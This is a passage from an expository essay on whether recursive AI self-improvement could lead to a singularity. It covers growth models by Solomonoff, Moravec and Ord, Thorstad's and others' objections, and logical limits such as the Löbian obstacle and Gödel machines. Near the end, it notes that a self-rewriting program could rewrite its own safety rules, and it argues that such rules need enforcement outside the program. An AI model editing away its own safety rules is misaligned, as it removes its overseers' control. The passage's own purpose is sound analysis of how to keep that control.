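Solomonoff did not believe that growth would actually become infinite. He wrote that infinities of this kind in science usually show that the equations stop being valid near that point. The assumption he doubted was that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially, because it had done so only through radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. In the case he thought realistic, the equations reached infinity in about 11 years, and he expected the community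 to grow at least a hundredfold in that time.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, made computer speed V depend on the world's stock of knowledge W. He began with V = e^W, so that each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the research and add knowledge in proportion to their speed, the solution is V = −1/t for negative t, and speed becomes infinite as t reaches zero. The singularity remains if people also add knowledge at a steady pace.

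Moravec considered V = e^W "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker versions. The equations still produced a singularity when speed grew only as e to the square root of W. They did not when speed was proportional to knowledge, but they did when it was proportional to knowledge squared, as it would be if computers became both faster and more numerous in step with knowledge. In every version, though, a given amount of computer work yields the same amount of new knowledge however much people already know, an assumption that Jones's fishing-out effect contradicts.

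### Faster than exponential, yet never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, any growth faster than exponential is singular. This comes from the choice of a power of A, and other choices behave differently. Ord therefore starts from the general form

dA/dt = f(A),

where f can be any function that stays positive as A rises. At capability A, a small further gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up all these times from the starting level to infinity gives the blow-up date:

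t∗ = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

Growth is singular if the integral is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. Otherwise, A has a finite value on every date, however fast it rises.

The simplest function that separates the two kinds of growth is f(A) = A log A. The percentage growth rate is then log A, which rises with A, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which grows very slowly but without bound, so A never becomes infinite. The solution is A₀^(e^t), an exponential of an exponential. If A starts at 10, it passes 500 at t = 1, 20 million at t = 2 and 10²⁰ at t = 3. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) makes the same distinction and reserves the word "singularity" for a blow-up in finite time.

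| Speed of growth, dA/dt | How A rises | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | In proportion to t² in the long run | No |
| A | Exponentially | No |
| A log A | Doubly exponentially | No |
| A(log A)² | Faster than any hyperbola | Yes |
| A² | As a hyperbola | Yes |
| e^A | Slower than any hyperbola until the last moment | Yes |

Genewein and colleagues write that only hyperbolic growth leads to an actual singularity, but two of the entries above are exceptions. In the exception for e^A, if A starts at zero and t is in years, the singularity comes after exactly one year, yet A is still only about 17 one second before it. A process can therefore look undramatic for most of the way to a singularity.

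The gap between exponential and singular growth is narrow. Raising the logarithm in A log A to any power above 1 brings back the singularity. Ord still finds A log A plausible if the two factors have different causes. For example, A could be the number of AI researchers, each of whom becomes slightly more productive as the others make discoveries. If each researcher's productivity is proportional to log A, their combined output is proportional to A log A. Ord grants that any fishing-out or stepping-on-toes effect could easily upset this balance.

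Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the singularity, had arrived at the same formula much earlier and did not expect a singularity in the mathematical sense. According to Ord, Kurzweil argued in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec that A log A was more plausible than a power above 1 because it avoids the infinity. He also thought that long-run data already showed doubly exponential growth, and found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. The first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, in the Kurzweil Library's copy, also says that growth rates will look almost vertical but "will still be finite". A blog post, *singularity as phase transition* (2011), notes that the book's appendix derives formulas for hyperbolic growth and then dismisses them for the same reason.

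### Improvement in rounds

All the models so far treat improvement as continuous, so an AI that gets slightly better at research speeds up research immediately. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test the next system before it can help, and Ord shows that this delay changes the result.

Let A_n be capability after n rounds of the loop. Then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n).

With f(A) = A², the continuous equation gave infinite capability at t = 1. If improvement instead comes in rounds that each take a year, capability starting from 1 grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over the first five years. This is extremely fast, but capability is still finite at every date. The same is true for any f, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before a given date, and each adds a finite amount.

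For a singularity the rounds themselves have to get shorter. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, by analogy with population growth, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Write T_n for the generation time of round n and ΔA_n for the gain in that round. His theorem is that growth is singular if and only if both of these hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite sum. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the ancient puzzle about infinitely many steps in a finite time.
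- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

If the times taken by the rounds have no finite sum, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so capability is still finite then. If the gains in capability have a finite sum, capability stays below a ceiling however many rounds there are. If the times have a finite sum and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish before a certain date, and by then capability has passed every finite level.

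Large gains in capability cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n of the time of the first. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no limit, so there is no singularity even if every round multiplies capability by 2^A. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 of the time of the first, which is only slightly shorter, there is a singularity even if that round adds only 1/n to capability. Capability still grows without limit, and the rounds take a finite total time, about 101 times the length of the first. Moravec found much the same threshold for computer speeds. The rounds shrink too slowly for a singularity if the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, but quickly enough if it is n² times as fast.

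Under the proportionality thesis, each machine can design one that is better by at least a fixed percentage, which more than satisfies the theorem's second condition. But the thesis leaves the generation time open, and if every round takes the same time, a fixed percentage gain produces only ordinary exponential growth. The series of shrinking gains that stops at 21% fails the second condition, however short the rounds become.

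A falling doubling time is not enough for a singularity either. A round that takes two seconds and quadruples capability has the same doubling time as one that takes a second and doubles it. If the gain per round keeps increasing while the rounds stay the same length, the doubling time falls towards zero without producing a singularity. In continuous models, only a carefully chosen function gives growth that is faster than exponential but not singular, but Ord argues that such growth is the default when improvement comes in rounds.

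### A floor under the generation time

Ord illustrates shrinking generation times with a simplified version of Solomonoff's model that has the same numbers as Chalmers's example. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years, each later one takes half as long as the last, and speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because something takes that long to manufacture or test. The first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 46.5 months in total, and leave computers 32 times as fast as at the start. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but now it takes a month, as does every doubling after it. Computers are 64 times as fast at the end of year four, when the original series reaches infinity, and about 260,000 times as fast a year later. After the fifth doubling, growth is exponential,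 at a factor of 4,096 a year, and there is no singularity.

The shortest time a round of improvement could take depends on which part of AI is improving. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on chips, takes decades. Finding better ways to train a model from scratch takes months, and changing the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools takes seconds. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system. An AI that kept rewriting its surrounding software but left the model unchanged would probably soon run out of useful changes.

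A partial reply is that progress can shorten the slow loops too. Forethought notes that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so each generation might take less time to train than the last. Ord accepts that this could shorten generation times a good deal, but expects every loop to eventually reach a minimum time. This is an engineering judgement that his theorem does not prove. Still, the Zeno condition requires generation times to shrink to zero, so a floor of one second would rule out a singularity just as a floor of one year would, though the two would lead to very different futures.

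On the path that Ord finds quite plausible, progress goes through four phases. At first people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over the research, generation times fall towards machine speeds and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generation times can fall no further, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off. The second exponential phase depends on each round of improvement adding a constant percentage to capability. If each round added only a constant amount, capability would rise in a straight line once generation times had stopped falling.

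### What goes to infinity

Whether growth is singular also depends on what A measures, but not on whether the scale is ordinary or logarithmic. If a quantity passes every finite level before some date, so does its logarithm. The choice of scale was a problem for the proportionality thesis, and it can change whether growth is super-exponential.

Ord applies this to chess, where Yudkowsky's evidence seemed to suggest that self-improvement would fizzle out. Chess ratings are logarithmic in the odds of winning. If a program gains the same number of rating points every year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, so slow growth in ratings is weak evidence of diminishing returns.

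A more serious difficulty is that one measure of a system can go to infinity while another stays finite. Engineers often measure reliability by how long a system runs before it fails. A system that fails once in 1,000 tasks averages 1,000 tasks between failures. If it improves until it never fails, that average becomes infinite, but its success rate rises only from 99.9% to 100%. Ord compares this to the infinity at the edge of a black hole in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations. Physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates, not the black hole itself.

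The same caution applies to a popular measure of AI progress, the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR. It is roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. The horizon could in principle become infinite, but Ord points out that this would only mean the AI never failed at the kind of task in the test. The AI might still be unable to learn continually, or be poor at original work. A longer horizon also would not by itself shorten the generation time, because it doesn't measure how fast the AI works.

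Efficiency, the A in the models built on Jones's equation, has a similar weakness, since it could reach a singularity in theory without producing ASI. Much recent AI progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. On problems without such a check, today's kinds of AI system might remain below human level even with unlimited computing.

### Why the models can still be useful

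Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability actually to become infinite. A model with a singularity can nevertheless describe part of a real process well, just as an exponential describes bacteria in a dish until they run short of food. For the bacteria, biologists often use

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K,

where K is the largest population the dish can support. If K is a million and there are 1,000 bacteria, the second term slows growth by only a thousandth, and nobody could tell the curve from an exponential. Near a million the same term brings growth to a halt. Ord suggests that a singular model could need a similar correction, one that is tiny at first and takes over later. The limits behind it might come from logic or physics, or from something as ordinary as a lack of suitable training data.

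Human population growth is a historical precedent for faster-than-exponential growth. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the past million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to a growth exponent of 2 in the equation for A. The model implies an infinite population at a finite date, but population growth has slowed since the 1960s. The model still describes most of human history better than an exponential does.

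In a model with a singularity, capability rises enormously in the short time before the singularity. If capability follows the curve A = 1/(1 − t), it rises from 1 to 10 in the first nine-tenths of the period before the singularity, and from 10 to 1,000 in most of the remaining tenth. Even if the model failed once capability reached 1,000, it would have correctly predicted a thousandfold rise.

Nobody can tell from part of a growth curve whether the rest of it leads to a singularity, because both the blow-up condition and the theorem about rounds depend on what happens at all later levels. Suppose AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, capability would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which grows faster than any exponential but is finite on every date. According to Ord, much of the economics-inspired literature would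 nevertheless suggest that this growth is hyperbolic. Measurements of capability are also noisy, and close to the threshold a small error in the exponent changes the predicted outcome. In Ord's view, an exponent above 1 over some range is some evidence for an explosion, but he would also look at how the exponent is changing and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

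Even without a singularity, an explosion could have most of the effects that people hope for or fear from one. Solomonoff considered a finite, hundredfold growth in the research community and compared its effect to a single year that brought relativity, quantum mechanics, cars, aircraft, space travel, nuclear weapons and computers. Ord's example is milder and keeps the shape of the growth curve. If AI made research ten times as fast, so that capability followed A(10t) instead of A(t), each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. Safety research and public institutions would have a tenth of the time to respond, unless AI sped them up as well.

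## The case that diminishing returns would stop it

When AI does AI research, it adds researchers, but the easy ideas also run out. Some sceptics about the singularity argue that the second effect will outweigh the first. The philosopher David Thorstad has made the fullest case for this view. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants that AI may come close to human intelligence, and that it makes sense to talk about a machine's general intelligence. But he questions how fast that intelligence would grow afterwards, and for how long.

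### What Thorstad rejects

The hypothesis, as Thorstad states it, has three parts. The general intelligence of self-improving AI systems grows. This growth accelerates over a sustained period. It continues until human history reaches a discontinuity, after which machines far more intelligent than people control humanity's future.

A few examples show how demanding the second part is. At 2% a year, intelligence would need almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would need 20 years. In Bostrom's worked example, it doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold in less than 18 months. Defenders of the hypothesis tend to have growth on this scale in mind. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, for instance, set their minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level.

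Thorstad stresses that the growth has to last. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to the world's population and projected that the population would become infinite by 2026. It is now a little over eight billion, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that a claim this strong starts out improbable and needs correspondingly strong evidence. He accepts that such growth may be physically possible, but showing that it is would not be enough. His argument is about the burden of proof, and it has much less force against a prediction of only a few years of progress at several times the usual pace.

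### Research that gets harder

Thorstad's second reason is the fishing-out effect, which makes new ideas harder and harder to find. His main evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They treat long-run growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by how much each achieves, so they measure research productivity by dividing a field's growth rate by its research effort. Across a range of industries, products and firms, they found that effort was rising substantially while productivity fell sharply. In their best-known example, keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund that applied the same method outside the United States and found a similar result.

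Thorstad adds figures from other studies. The US Food and Drug Administration approved more than 40 drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

Thorstad thinks AI systems doing research could escape part of the problem. Human scientists have to learn more and more knowledge, which machines are good at storing, before they can contribute anything new. But the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them. He also warns that a small effect compounds. If each doubling of capability took 10% more work than the last, the fiftieth doubling would take more than 100 times as much work as the first.

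However, that example leaves out the researchers that better AI would add. Suppose each doubling of AI's efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers. By the fiftieth doubling, the work is about 100 times as hard, but there are more than 500 trillion times as many researchers to do it. Progress would have sped up enormously unless something else had stopped it. An explosion is therefore possible even if research productivity falls, and it depends on whether the return to research effort, r, is above or below 1.

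The chip figures can be used to estimate r. At one doubling every two years, chip density doubled between 21 and 22 times from 1971 to 2014, the period Thorstad discusses. Research effort rose 18-fold, which is just over four doublings. In Jones's model, that makes r about 5, far above the threshold. So chips, the standard example of falling research productivity, would have met the condition for an explosion if they had been doing the research.

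They were not, and each generation of chips also needed new factories, which set a minimum time between generations. Past returns also don't guarantee future ones. In agriculture, 60% more spending did not keep growth steady. Returns differ so much between fields that we cannot infer from chips, drugs or crops which side of the threshold AI research is on.

### Bottlenecks and physical constraints

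Even if ideas stayed easy to find, one slow step could limit overall progress. Thorstad takes this third argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of the work in a process can become instantaneous but the last tenth cannot get any faster, the whole process can run at most ten times as fast. Thorstad suspects that some software is already near its best achievable performance, because people have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for decades. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power supplies, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

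His fourth argument is that growth runs into physical constraints, as Moore's law has. Packing more transistors into the same area makes chips harder to cool, new chip plants cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Engineers may find ways around some of these limits, but Thorstad expects growth to slow while they look.

Both arguments are good reasons to expect growth to slow eventually, but neither is a reason to expect it soon. Even if research could speed up only tenfold, it would pack a decade of progress into each year, as in Ord's example. A bottleneck prevents any real acceleration only if it already takes up most of the time. If the step that cannot be sped up takes half the time, automation can at most double the pace.

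### Computing power and intelligence

Thorstad's fifth reason would apply from the start. Computing power has grown exponentially, but he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling underground oil reservoirs. In all five, exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance.

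Transistor counts also suggest diminishing returns. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence lags behind hardware like this, even exponential growth in intelligence would need hardware to grow faster than exponentially. Thorstad suggests that hyperbolic growth would need hardware to grow faster still.

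This argument depends heavily on the choice of scale, as Ord's point about logarithmic chess ratings shows. Thorstad invites critics of his measures to supply one that has grown exponentially, and says nobody had yet supplied a plausible one. METR's time horizon, the length of task that the best models can complete, is now a candidate. When METR introduced it in 2025, it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Thorstad could reply that task length doesn't measure intelligence. But the loop requires growth only in the ability to do AI research, not in general intelligence, and neither chess ratings nor transistor counts measure that ability.

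### Bostrom's reading of history

Thorstad then examines Bostrom's reasons for expecting recalcitrance, the resistance to improvement, to stay low. He finds three plausible but overinterpreted. Developers could soon make the first brain emulation run faster by simulating its neurons in less detail, they could train a machine on the entire Library of Congress, and they could buy more hardware. Each would help for a while, but Thorstad notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress and "this knowledge has only taken us so far". Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight might be enough, and that machines might begin to apply general reasoning to their own design. Thorstad regards these two reasons as restatements of what Bostrom hopes to show.

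Bostrom and Thorstad also disagree about Moore's law. With constant recalcitrance, a machine's intelligence I grows only exponentially if its design effort is proportional to I. For intelligence to become infinite after 18 months, Bostrom has to assume that recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I. He justifies this by supposing that hardware capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort rose 18-fold and that hardware capacity is not the same as intelligence.

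The first of these replies is weaker than it looks. Thorstad defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more unit of improvement, but the 18-fold figure is the increase in effort needed for one more doubling. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip and the number engineers added each year both rose roughly three-million-fold, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. If design effort is proportional to capacity, as Bostrom assumes, these figures give a growth exponent of about 1.8, which is less than Bostrom's 2 but still enough for singular growth. Thorstad's objection therefore has to rest on the second reply, which depends on the argument that intelligence lags behind hardware.

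### Being intelligent and designing intelligence

Thorstad is more persuasive about Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Chalmers supported it with the gap between Turing and an average person, but Thorstad points out that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, before anyone could have used up the easy ideas. The example also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, though many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Limiting the example to design ability doesn't fix it, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything at all, or that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person.

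The AI researcher Toby Walsh had made a similar distinction in 2016. His paper *The Singularity May Never Be Near* gives six arguments against a runaway process. One is that being good at a task differs from being good at getting better at it. A program can become superb at Go without getting any better at learning. Another is that speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. The other four are diminishing returns, limits on intelligence, the computational difficulty of some problems, and the lack of any reason to treat human-level intelligence as a special threshold.

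The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) includes that last argument in its summary of Walsh's case, but human level matters because people currently design AI. Once machines design AI better than people do, they can take over the work, even if nothing else is special about that level. The distinction between performing and improving is also weaker for systems that write software and run experiments, because AI research consists largely of those activities.

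In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) examined all six arguments and reached similar conclusions, but thought a singularity more likely than Walsh did. Walsh has since called AI "perhaps the next step in our evolution" at a writers' festival, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Toby Walsh on the AI singularity*. The remark is compatible with his earlier paper, since machines could surpass people without a runaway process.

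The writer Ramez Naam, in a passage quoted by the essayist Gwern, supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor only about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team (the square root of 2), which is 70% as intelligent as the AI itself.

But this calculation applies a stricter standard to the AI than to its makers. If a team with an intelligence of 1 built a machine with an intelligence of 2, it solved a problem of difficulty 4. A machine twice as intelligent as the team should be able to solve a problem of difficulty 8, and so build a successor with an intelligence of about 2.8. Later machines reach 3.4, 3.7 and 3.8, and the series levels off at 4. Naam's assumption does prevent an endless explosion, but only after machines are four times as intelligent as the entire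 original team.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves objected to Kurzweil's date of 2045 in a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that as scientists learn more about a natural system such as the brain, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories to go further, an effect they called the "complexity brake." Progress in understanding the brain would therefore slow, while Kurzweil's forecast required it to speed up.

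AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the argument that human-level AI requires software as well as hardware. To get the software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch, and Allen and Greaves expected none of these by 2045. One of their examples, which Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* also discusses, is bird flight. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight without knowing how the parts work together.

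Cannon (2011) replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Kurzweil complained in his own reply, reposted as *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), that the article cited only an essay from 2001 and ignored the arguments in *The Singularity Is Near*.

Developers eventually built AI from scratch by training large neural networks on text and other data. The resulting systems outperform people at many intellectual tasks, although nobody has a detailed theory of the brain. The complexity brake may well be real in neuroscience, but it did not hold AI back as Allen and Greaves expected. They also did not think it made a singularity impossible. *Existential risk from AI*, an online collection of notes, quotes their concession that "this kind of singularity might one day occur".

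### Minds and their surroundings

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, went further in a 2017 essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". In a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet argued that intelligence depends on its situation, so general intelligence does not exist. He said that people's environment, not their brains, currently limits their intelligence, and that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilization. A machine with a better brain would therefore gain little until everything around it had improved too. Chollet also argued that civilization already improves itself, at a roughly linear pace despite spending ever more on research.

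Chollet begins his case against general intelligence with the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that most of those problems come from worlds without patterns, unlike ours.

Yudkowsky's example is a coin that may be biased. One method always gives heads a 73% chance, which is perfect for one particular coin and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession learns from the flips instead. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

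(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at ½ before the first flip and at 5/6 after four heads and no tails. After a few hundred flips, its estimate is close to the true figure for almost any coin. People are more general still, because they also notice repeating patterns such as heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, while Laplace's rule uses only the fact that a third of those flips are heads. One method can therefore be more general than another in any world that has patterns, even though no method is best in every conceivable world.

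Chollet's evidence about culture includes feral children, who grow up without human company and never fully acquire language. Yudkowsky replies that children reliably had company as humans evolved, so natural selection did not favor brains that could do without it. Engineers may find designs that evolution did not, as they did with wheels and steel frames. Human Go players learn from teachers and a long tradition of recorded games, and the first AlphaGo also learned from such records. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero went far beyond human level after three days of playing only against itself.

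Go is a favourable case, though, because the rules are fixed, each game takes almost no time or equipment, and the result is always clear. In much of science, testing a new idea requires an experiment that takes time and equipment, so Chollet's point still holds there as an argument about bottlenecks. To support his claim of impossibility, he would also have to show that an AI's surroundings could not improve along with it, and many of those surroundings are software that the AI could rewrite.

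As Thorstad notes, Chollet proposed in 2019 defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and the experience it gets. This definition is still relative to a range of tasks, but it allows one system to be more intelligent than another across that range.

### What remains of the hypothesis

Some defenders have responded to this criticism by making weaker claims. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* is the abstract of a talk at the University of Hong Kong's AI & Humanity Lab. The lab's events listing gives no speaker or date, but the entries around it run from November 2024 to March 2025. The speaker accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change what large AI models can do by enough to matter for safety.

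Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) take a similar position in *Rebooting the singularity*. They argue that a weak version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong one, has much better arguments behind it and faces less compelling objections. They also defend the strong version, using evidence from machine learning and a new mathematical model. Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers University, announced the paper in July 2025 and said there were fewer good arguments against the hypothesis than many philosophers assume.

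A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned the model's assumption that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. The commenter argued that identical copies share the same blind spots, and that science advances through disagreement between different people. Kirk-Giannini replied with the example of Ava, a talented researcher whom a company could duplicate. Her copies could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to accept weaker candidates. The commenter agreed that a few copies of Ava would add output roughly in proportion, but expected diminishing returns after that. If the commenter is right, the stepping-on-toes effect is stronger for AI than the model assumes, and r is lower.

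Yet the weak version is still possible even if r is below 1. In Forethought's example of slowing growth, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, each taking 1.5 times as long as the one before. Five doublings take about 26 months and make the technology 32 times as efficient. If people alone had doubled its efficiency once a year, the same gain would have taken five years. Growth slows throughout, so this is not the kind of explosion Thorstad attacks, but people would still have less than half the time to adapt.

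To rule out this kind of burst, a sceptic has to show that automation adds little to research. Three of the arguments could do that: that a bottleneck already takes up most of the work, that copies of an AI add little to one another, or that more computing power brings little more research ability. Whether any of them is true of AI research is an empirical question that general evidence about chips or crops does not answer. Fishing-out and physical constraints are much better arguments against growth that accelerates through many orders of magnitude, and Ord's result about generation times is a separate reason to doubt that growth would become infinite. Thorstad sets aside weaker, economic versions of the hypothesis, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration, so his conclusion does not reject all acceleration.

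## Limits set by logic, computation and physics

How fast returns diminish depends on how hard research turns out to be, which only evidence can settle. Other arguments against a singularity appeal to theorems of logic and computer science or to the laws of physics, which no amount of research could change. Such a limit might make self-improvement impossible, cap how far it can go, or only rule out a guarantee that it will work. People sometimes cite a theorem that only rules out a guarantee as though it showed improvement to be impossible.

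### What a program cannot prove about its successor

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that if a system of axioms is consistent, is strong enough for arithmetic and has proofs that a machine can check, then some true statements cannot be proved in it. He also showed that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. A program that changes itself only when it can prove the change useful will therefore miss some useful changes.

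Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that a system that can prove the sentence "if this system proves P, then P is true" can also prove P itself. A system that could prove the sentence for every P could therefore prove that 0 = 1.

Suppose a program is to replace itself with a successor that reasons from the same axioms and acts on whatever it proves. To approve the successor once and for all, the program would have to prove that everything provable from those axioms is true, which only an inconsistent system can do. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, the Löbian obstacle, in 2013. The program could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but over a long line of successors the axioms would have to keep getting weaker. Zhang and colleagues note that reasoning with probabilities instead of certainties avoids part of the problem.

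By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This limit applies to judging whether a revised program is an improvement. Suppose the revised program first runs some other program, Q, to the end and then does its job better than before. The revision is an improvement only if Q eventually stops. A program that could always recognise improvements could therefore determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

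However, a self-improving program doesn't have to judge every possible change. It can use a checker that returns "yes", "no" or "don't know", and adopt only the changes that get a "yes". Rice's theorem means that the checker will always return "don't know" for some changes, but not that the program will run out of good ones. Human programmers have improved software for decades under the same limit.

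### The Gödel machine and the alternative of testing

In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) described the Gödel machine, a design for a program that improves itself by proof alone. It starts with one routine that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about its surroundings, and the reward it should maximize, which takes into account the computing resources it uses.

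The search routine produces pairs, each containing a possible rewrite and an attempted proof. A successful proof must show that making the rewrite now would bring a higher expected reward than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code as it is would mean continuing to search, so the proof must show that waiting for a better rewrite is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms. Once a proof succeeds, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the search routine.

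Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, even if it has unlimited computing power. A real machine must also ignore improvements whose proofs are too long for it to find. He adds that people could not do much about an unprovable improvement either. That reply is weak because people adopt most improvements without proof. Engineers test a new wing in a wind tunnel, and doctors test a new drug by giving it to some patients and not to others.

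Programs can test changes too. According to Zhang and colleagues, developers of practical self-improving systems have given up on proof and rely on measured performance. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, judges changes to its own code by benchmark scores. The Huxley Gödel Machine also estimates how well the descendants of a modified version are likely to perform.

None of the three theorems prevents this, but testing can't provide certainty. If a change passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, and higher in situations unlike the tests. The risk also accumulates over repeated changes. If each accepted change had a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of getting through 100 rounds without a harmful one would be 37%. A developer who keeps old versions can undo a harmful change if someone notices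 it.

The logical limits rule out guarantees, which matters more for human control than for the speed of progress. Zhang and colleagues prove that a program able to rewrite all of its code could also rewrite any safety rule in that code. They conclude that such rules must be enforced somewhere the program cannot modify.

### A threshold for self-reference

Von Neumann showed in the 1940s that, contrary to an older intuition, a machine above a certain level of complexity can make machines at least as complex as itself. His design for a self-reproducing machine has a constructor that builds whatever a tape describes, a copier that duplicates the tape, and a controller that runs them in turn. If the tape describes the whole machine, the offspring is a complete copy with its own tape. A change to the tape can add a new function, which later generations inherit.

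Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for recursive self-improvement. They start from a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which guarantees that a program can obtain and use its own source code. They use it to construct a program that reads its code, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, scores the result, and produces a modified version to run next. The step limit avoids the obstacle posed by Rice's theorem, because anyone can find out what a program does in its first million steps by running it that long.

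They prove that a program of this kind could reach any other program through a finite series of modifications, but the result is very far from showing that this is feasible. One method in the proof tries every possible addition to the code in order of length. Reaching a particular addition of 1,000 bits that way would take at least 2^1000 attempts, or about 10^301.

They also prove a converse, that a self-contained program able to deliberately change every part of itself must include a complete description of itself and a means of reading it. Zhang and colleagues think no one has shown that today's language models meet this condition. A model has far too many weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to read them all at once, and studies have reached different conclusions about whether models can predict their own behaviour better than another model can.

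But an AI system at a company can rely on the company's computers and people to do whatever it can't. It could also copy, alter and test the file containing its weights without reading it. People built today's models without a complete description of those models or of their own brains. The threshold may therefore limit what one program can do to itself in isolation, but it does not prevent a loop in which AI systems design and test their successors.

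### What a closed program can learn

Another argument is that a program cannot learn anything new about the world by talking to itself. The mathematical basis is the data-processing inequality. Suppose X is some fact about the world, Y is the data a program receives, and Z is whatever the program works out from Y alone. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A program with last year's weather records can work out a lot about the climate, but it can't find out whether it is raining today.

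Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, apply this kind of reasoning to models that train on their own output. Let Q be the probabilities that the current model gives to different texts, and R those of its successor. If the successor trains only to match the current model's output, its average loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

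where H(Q) does not depend on the successor and D(Q‖R), which is never negative, measures how far R is from Q. The loss is lowest when R equals Q, so a perfect student is an exact copy of its teacher.

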